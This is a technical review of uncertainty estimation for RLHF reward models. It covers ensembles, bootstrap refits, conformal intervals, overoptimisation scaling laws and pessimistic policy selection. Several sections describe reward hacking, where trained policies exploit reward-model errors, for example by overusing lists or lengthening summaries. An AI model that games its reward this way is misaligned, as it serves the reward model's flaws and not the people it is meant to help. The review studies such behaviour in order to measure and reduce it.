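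The benefit is large for Qwen and modest for Pythia. The precision of the Qwen figures is unclear because the paper gives about 20 samples per figure in one place and 60 to 69 in another. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with five heads, the failure rate of standard training at the tightest limit rose from 27.7% to 48.2%. Standard training ignores the variance, so something else must have caused the rise, perhaps the choice of heads.

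All 20 heads share one network and one set of votes, so the failure rates apply to drawing another head, not to drawing another data set or fine-tuning another model. The variances come from raw scores and therefore include the harmless offsets. An offset that affects all responses equally adds the same amount to every variance, which makes reliable and unreliable scores look more alike. The method might work better with the offsets removed.

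In simulations with a known answer, the risk of a worse policy was 3.4% when uncertainty was ignored. Weighting by the variance from a five-member ensemble reduced the risk to 2.3%, but with three members the risk rose to 5.2% because the variance estimate was very noisy.

A companion paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), instead multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score. Banerjee et al. used the Gemma ensemble as the reward and trained 80 GPT-2 policies by the standard method and 80 by the variance-aware one. Under a larger reward model, treated as the truth, 29% of the standard policies and 5% of the variance-aware ones scored below the reference policy. The average scores, 0.31 and 0.34, did not differ significantly.

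These policies were all optimised for the average of the same ten heads, so the 80 results vary because of randomness in policy training, not because the reward changed. The penalty weights in the published formulas also differ. The standard method uses a weight of 1, while the variance-aware method uses the variance, which is typically 4 or 5 for this kind of ensemble on the benchmark. A stronger penalty keeps policies closer to the reference and could by itself make bad results rarer. A control with a uniformly stronger penalty would show how much it matters where the uncertainty is.

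### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty to each score:

- An ensemble of 20 small neural networks reads the features of a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, modifies the layers of the language model itself.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network's final features, and 20 such random patterns give 20 scores.
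- A Bayesian linear head calculates the uncertainty of its weights from a formula.

None of the four resamples the comparisons. In the first two, members differ in their starting weights. Training for the small networks can include a penalty that keeps each one close to its random starting weights, to preserve disagreement. Another penalty pulls the scores towards zero, because arbitrary offsets would otherwise inflate the ensemble's standard deviation.

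Each method gives an interval for a response's score. To get an upper limit for the chance that response A beats response B, *RewardUQ* uses the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's. These limits can be much too wide because errors that both scores share don't cancel. The intervals that Liu, Lu and Sun used to compare two answers can be too wide for the same reason.

The test of these limits wouldn't detect that. It groups comparisons with similar upper limits and adds a penalty only if A wins more often than the group's average limit. Limits of 0% and 100% for every comparison would incur no penalty. The penalty was below 0.01 for the two models the paper examines most closely, but the tuning procedure had already applied that cut-off on other data. The test also uses group averages, so limits that are too low for some comparisons can be offset by others in the group.

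A separate ranking score rewards narrow intervals. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

For example, suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident about 400 of those and about 20 of the ones it gets wrong. Its score is 400/840 − 20/360, or 0.42.

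By this measure, the Bayesian head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the small networks when trained on one of the three data sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that read features from a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general language model.

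This finding partly supports Gleave and Irving's explanation. The shared starting point strongly affects the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but a better starting point improved them without making the members more diverse. Part of the improvement is higher accuracy, which the ranking score also rewards. The final scores also depend on the 26 million earlier comparisons, but a developer who bootstraps only the new comparisons treats the earlier ones as fixed.

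*RewardUQ* evaluated the uncertainty estimates on their own and did not train policies against any of these models, so its results don't show which method would work best on the unusual responses that a policy learns to produce.

### Intervals for ratings

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one reward model instead of an ensemble. They train it on numerical ratings to predict a range of quantiles for a response's rating. The median, which the rating would exceed half the time, serves as the reward.

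They then set aside 20% of the training data to calibrate the intervals. The quantiles divide the rating scale into segments that should be equally likely to contain the rating. For each held-out response, they start from the narrowest block and count how many neighbouring segments they need to include the actual rating. For new responses, they use the number that is enough for 90% of the held-out ones. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if new responses and ratings come from the same source as the held-out ones.

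To compare methods, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses that each method considered most certain and calculated how much of the variation in ratings its predictions explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best rival | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

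The ensemble's disagreement was again informative but weak. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each method picks its own half. On UltraFeedback, the published errors imply that the ratings had a variance of 3.4 in the random half, 1.3 in the ensemble's half and 1.9 in the new method's half. Explaining a large share of the variation is harder when the ratings vary less. The new method also had the lowest average error on all three data sets, a measure that doesn't depend on that variance in the same way. The table of results doesn't report how often the intervals contained the rating, which is the property that the calibration is meant to guarantee.

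These are prediction intervals for a single rating, so they include the disagreement between raters, which doesn't disappear with more data. A confidence interval for the average rating would shrink towards zero width as data accumulated. If raters are evenly split between 2 and 4 on some response, a 90% prediction interval has to run from 2 to 4 even after a million ratings, although the average is known almost exactly. A wide interval therefore doesn't mean the fitted optimum would move if the developer collected new data.

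Pan and colleagues also propose giving responses with wide intervals less influence in policy training. In the abstract they report less reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward model), but their published experiments include no policy training, and in the limitations section they leave that evaluation to future work. The coverage guarantee would be hard to keep during policy training, because training moves the policy away from the responses used for calibration.

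### What to call a cloud of refitted optima

An ensemble called a "bootstrap" may not be trained on resampled data. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method as a bootstrap ensemble, and *RewardUQ* lists it among those with resampled data. But Lou and colleagues describe three models that differ in their seeds, the starting weights of their scoring layers and their mini-batches (the small groups of examples used at each training step). Their description doesn't mention drawing a new data set for any of the models. Three members are also very few, given how badly a three-member variance did in Banerjee's simulations.

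Suppose a company tunes the length of its chatbot's answers against each of 20 fine-tuned reward models and plots the 20 best lengths. If the models differ only in their heads (the scoring layers), the spread shows how sensitive the best length is to the heads' starting weights. If each model comes from a separate full fine-tuning run on the same votes, the spread shows training variation. If each run also uses its own resample of the votes, the company could treat the spread as an estimate of repeatability, meaning roughly how much the best length would vary if it collected similar votes and trained again from the same pretrained model.

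Even this last plot isn't a 95% confidence region. Twenty values are too few to locate the 2.5% and 97.5% points. If they came from 20 real repetitions with new votes, another repetition would fall outside their range about 9.5% of the time (2/21). The range of 20 resamples may miss more often. Above all, nobody has measured how often such a region contains the true optimum, and none of the experiments in this section tried to.

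The company could measure the region's coverage by treating one reward model as the truth, drawing votes from it, training a new ensemble on them and checking whether the region contains the known optimum. Repeating this 100 times would require 2,000 fine-tuning runs, and an estimated coverage of 90% would have a standard error of three percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to fine-tune their Gemma model once, so 2,000 runs on the same equipment would take more than 11 years. The model treated as the truth should also come from different pretraining than the ensemble, because otherwise the simulation would leave out errors that all the members share.

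## A policy trained against the reward model: uncertainty at the point it reaches

Like the fitted optimum of a linear reward model, a policy trained against a reward model favours responses whose scores are inflated by the model's errors. Scores near the optimum therefore tend to be less reliable than scores elsewhere.

Suppose a policy writes ten equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 too high. If the true scores are also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top-scoring response has an average fitted score of 2.18 and an average true score of 1.09. With 1,000 responses, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29.

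Choosing from more responses increases both the overestimate and the true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that this holds whenever true scores and errors are normal and independent. The true score then rises on average by a fixed fraction of any rise in the fitted score.

Rare, large errors behave differently. Suppose all the scores are exact, except that one response in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it a fitted score of 10 and a true score of −1:

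| Responses to choose from | Chance of choosing a flawed one | Average true score of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.51 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.56 |

Past some point, more optimisation raises the fitted score and lowers the true one, which is overoptimisation.

### A small region in the wrong place

More comparisons don't remove an error that recurs in every data set of the same kind. The company that tuned its chatbot's answer length estimated a best value of 0.31 from 800 votes, with a standard error of 0.080. Suppose its voters were in a hurry, and each unit of length raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.1 more than it would have with careful readers. This would move the fitted optimum by 0.1/(2 × 0.524), or 0.095.

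With 800 votes, the 95% interval contains the careful readers' optimum in about 78% of repetitions. With 80,000 votes, the interval practically never contains it, because the standard error falls to 0.008 and the careful readers' optimum is 12 standard errors away.

### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true score at every stage of training, and human judgements are expensive. In 2022, Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI instead used a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels and optimised policies against each proxy.

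One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (the top-scoring response out of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55), but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

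Gao and colleagues describe these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly, from 5.9 at n = 1,000 to 10.0 at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they estimated it during training. The fitted gold rewards are

best-of-n:  R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d(α − β log d).

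Here α and β are coefficients fitted to each curve, and β is no longer the weight of the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The evidence for the other form is weaker because they chose it after trying several on the data. It can't hold at the start of training, since its slope at d = 0 is infinite, but a version without that defect extrapolated worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tried the same form on methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and the form's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

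Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to ordinary noise, and most of β to failures on responses unlike the training data. If all errors were normal and independent, the gold reward would never start to fall and there would be no best distance to estimate. The location of the peak therefore depends on the errors that the original comparisons contain the least information about.

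### The best distance and its error

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the best distance. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α/(2β).

For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so

d = exp(α/β − 1).

The gold reward at the peak is α²/(4β) in the first case and β times the best d in the second. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

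Both distances depend only on the ratio α/β. This table shows what a 10% error in that ratio does when its true value is 4, a number chosen for illustration:

| α/β | Best d, best-of-n | Best n | Best d, reinforcement learning | KL at that d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1.8 | 68 | 13.5 | 181 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 147 | 20.1 | 403 |
| 4.4 | 2.2 | 343 | 30.0 | 898 |

For reinforcement learning, a 10% overestimate raises the best distance from about 20 to 30 and more than doubles the KL budget. For best-of-n, the distance increases by only 10%, but n also more than doubles because n grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

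The loss in reward is proportionally smaller than these movements. If training stops at k times the best distance, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning gives a fraction k(1 − log k) of the peak reward. If the best distance is 20, stopping at 30 loses about 10% of the peak reward, and stopping at 13.5 loses about 6%. At e times the best distance, or about 55, the gain is zero. For best-of-n the fraction is k(2 − k), so a 10% error in the distance loses 1%. When the ratio is uncertain, stopping somewhat early is safer than stopping late.

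The easiest way to build a confidence interval for the best distance, d, is to start with one for the ratio α/β. Fieller's method gives that interval from the two estimates and their covariance, and applying exp(α/β − 1) to its ends gives an interval for d with the same coverage. An interval of 3.6 to 4.4 for the ratio would become 13.5 to 30.0 for d, which extends further above the estimate than below it. This assumes that the fitted form is right.

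### What a bootstrap of the best distance would need

Resampling the points along one measured curve and refitting α and β isn't enough to capture the uncertainty, because neighbouring points aren't independent. In reinforcement learning, they come from successive versions of the same policy, trained on the same reward model, so an error in that reward model can shift the whole curve without adding visible scatter around it.

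Resampling the prompts used for evaluation is a little better, since it shows how precisely the experimenters measured this particular curve. To find out how far the peak would move with other comparisons, a developer has to repeat the whole procedure:

1. Resample the comparisons, by person or prompt if that is how they arose.
2. Train a new reward model on the resample, with a fresh seed.
3. Train a new policy against it and save versions at several distances.
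4. Measure the gold reward of each version and refit the curve.

Two hundred resamples require 200 reward models and 200 policies. In the gold-reward design, drawing fresh data sets is better than resampling, because the gold model can label new comparisons with little compute. Twenty fresh data sets would give a direct estimate of the standard deviation of the logarithm of the best distance, with an error of about 16% and no bootstrap approximation. Developers who rely on human votes can't do this.

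They also have no gold reward for the last step, so people have to judge every version. Suppose the policy at the peak beats the initial one in 75% of comparisons, and the score gap, measured in log-odds, follows the fitted curve. The version at d = 30 would then win 47.1% of comparisons with the one at d = 20, and detecting that difference reliably takes about 2,400 votes. Those votes must also be independent of the ones used to train the reward model, or the measurement would share the reward model's errors.

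Best-of-n takes much less compute to bootstrap because it doesn't require training a policy. A developer can generate one large pool of responses, obtain their gold scores once, and rank the pool with each refitted reward model. A single ranking of N responses gives the expected result for every n up to N. The top-ranked response, for example, wins in a fraction n/N of all subsets of size n. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, but a bootstrap would repeat only the steps of training the proxy and scoring the responses with it.

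### Setting the budget from the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but no clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't.

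Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain. They assume that gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the initial policy is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

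The KL budget and the comparison data both limit how well the policy can do. A policy with a KL budget of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of them are relevant to the prompt, that leaves about 2pM. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better than the best of those 2pM.

This suggests a budget that grows like log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or about ten times as many responses in best-of-n sampling. But this rule doesn't determine how large the budget should be. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable involves log(p√(2M)) instead. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the two logarithms are 7.6 and 1.5, which correspond to n of about 5,400 and 11. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts either.

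The theory also explains the ceiling on the gold reward better than it explains the later fall. The proof assumes a correct model and uses the average gold reward given the data as the proxy. The expected gold reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so exceeding the budget wastes effort but doesn't lower the expected gold reward. With a real proxy, the gold reward falls because the model is wrong somewhere.

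Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then took the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Returns to extra comparisons clearly diminish very fast, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy the difference was not significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better, though √(log M) fitted significantly better for both larger proxies with noiseless labels.

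These fits concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the recommended budget. The far end of each curve is also based on little data. Each of the 128 test prompts had 8,192 responses, so the estimate at n = 8,192 uses a single response per prompt.

### Ensembles as a guard

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them should get lower scores from the others. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five models give response X the scores 3.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and response Y the scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8:

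| Combined score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Lowest of the five | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The mean favours X because of one extreme score, while the two cautious rules favour Y.

Their experiments followed the gold-reward design, with a gold model of seven billion parameters. In some runs, they reversed a random quarter of the labels. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the cautious rules did not overoptimise, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three still ended well above the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

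In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced gold reward. Disagreement between the five models grew during training, to about 2.5 to 3 times its initial level when the policy maximised their mean. With noisy labels and a penalty on the variance, it grew by only about 20%. An ensemble's spread on ordinary responses can therefore poorly predict its spread at the optimum.

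Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. At the largest size, with three billion parameters, the 25 models for summarising Reddit posts were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But two of them often chose different summaries as the best:

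| Summaries to choose from | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

This directly measures how far a fitted optimum moves between refits when the comparisons stay the same. A bootstrap that starts every refit from one pretrained model would miss the additional movement shown in the last column.

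The models chose different summaries but mostly scored each other's choices highly. On average, a model scored a random summary at 0.67 and its top choice out of 64 at 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored it at 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappears when a differently pretrained model does the scoring. This fraction understates how much the gain is inflated, because all the models were trained on the same judgements.

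Ensembles with different pretraining seeds protected policies better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. For a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues report these average rewards from a larger evaluator after reinforcement learning, where each ensemble used the mean of five models:

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
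|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakens and the policy moves further, all three eventually get worse. Better ensembles raise the peak and move it, so the best KL budget differs between reward models. The evaluator probably understates overoptimisation because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those data showed more overoptimisation.

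Some errors survived in every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, the policy used lists in roughly 50% of its answers. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual consistency, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the ensemble members scored these changes as improvements, so their optima would have clustered tightly in the wrong place.

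The two studies differ in their data, which may explain much of the disagreement. Coste and colleagues took labels from a gold model and added random errors. An ensemble can average out or expose independent errors like these most easily. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements, which can contain consistent biases that every ensemble member learns.

### Choosing for the worst case

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study a linear reward model with known features in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assuming the true reward is also linear. The fitted weights converge to the true ones in the directions that the comparisons cover. But for every sample size above one, there are problems in which the response with the highest fitted score has a true reward at least 0.1 below the best, on average. One badly overestimated response is enough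 to cause this, and rarely compared responses are the most likely to be overestimated.

Their remedy starts with a confidence set for the weights, as the projection method does. For each policy, they find the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it, and choose the policy with the highest lower bound. If the data cover the good responses well enough, the shortfall is at most proportional to √((p + log(1/δ))/n) with probability 1 − δ, where p is now the number of features and n the number of comparisons.

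Suppose two responses have scores, relative to the current model's answer, of 1.0 ± 0.1 for A and 1.3 ± 0.9 for B. Choosing by fitted score gives B, but choosing by lower bound gives A, because A's bound is 0.9 and B's is 0.4. A confidence region for the best response would have to contain both, since B's true score could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2. The pessimistic choice of A is therefore little evidence of where the optimum is. Choosing by lower bound may keep missing the optimum until someone collects more comparisons of B, but meanwhile the company has an answer that is very probably better than its current one.

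Neither Zhu and colleagues' guarantee nor a confidence region protects against a wrong model. If the hurried voters had made every fitted score for long answers too high, the whole confidence set and the lower bound would shift with those scores.

### New votes on new outputs

After a round of training, developers usually ask people to compare responses from the new policy, because those are the responses users will see. The formulas for how far the best answer length would move with a fresh or enlarged batch assume more votes on the same comparisons, so they don't apply to this new data.

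The new data can differ greatly from the first round's, as the example with one flawed response in 1,000 shows. A first round of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, of which about two have the flaw. There is a 14% chance that none does, in which case no resample can contain one either. If the developer next compares responses chosen by best-of-1,000 sampling, about 1,260 of the 2,000 will have the flaw. Judges would reject the flawed responses whenever a sound alternative was available, and the refitted optimum would move a long way. The developer could not have predicted this from the first round's bootstrap, because the movement comes from correcting an error rather than from chance.

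Gao and colleagues estimated what repeated rounds might achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The rounds add βd log k to the result and make the best total distance k times as long, so with α/β = 4 and four rounds that distance would be about 80 instead of 20. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily short rounds, since it would then give unlimited reward, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds.

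*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation. Overoptimisation tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but the gains diminished from round to round, which suggests that α and β don't stay the same. Restarting each new policy from the original model was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round, even with a better reward model.

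Some methods choose new comparisons to be as unlike the old ones as possible. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, compares responses from the latest policy with responses from a second policy, chosen because the existing data contain the least information about how the two differ. ("Bootstrapping" here means self-improvement, not resampling.) A confidence set contains the reward models that explain all the comparisons nearly as well as the best fit, and the next policy is the one with the largest worst-case improvement over the last across that set. For linear rewards, Jia proves that the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof again assumes that the model can represent the true reward.

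The optimum can therefore change between rounds because the votes, the responses, the starting policy or the training run differ. A different training run alone can have a large effect. In Eisenstein's experiments, two reward models with the same pretraining and the same votes differed on which of 64 summaries scored highest 57% of the time. If a second round changed the choice for 60% of prompts, that would be weak evidence that the new votes had any effect on the model.

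To separate the causes, a developer could use part of the second round's budget to repeat the first round, collecting fresh responses from the original policy to similar prompts and having the same pool of judges compare them. Fitting a reward model to that batch alone shows how far the optimum moves because of sampling and training. If the optimum moves much further with a batch of equal size from the new policy, the new responses have probably exposed an error that the first round's confidence region did not account for.
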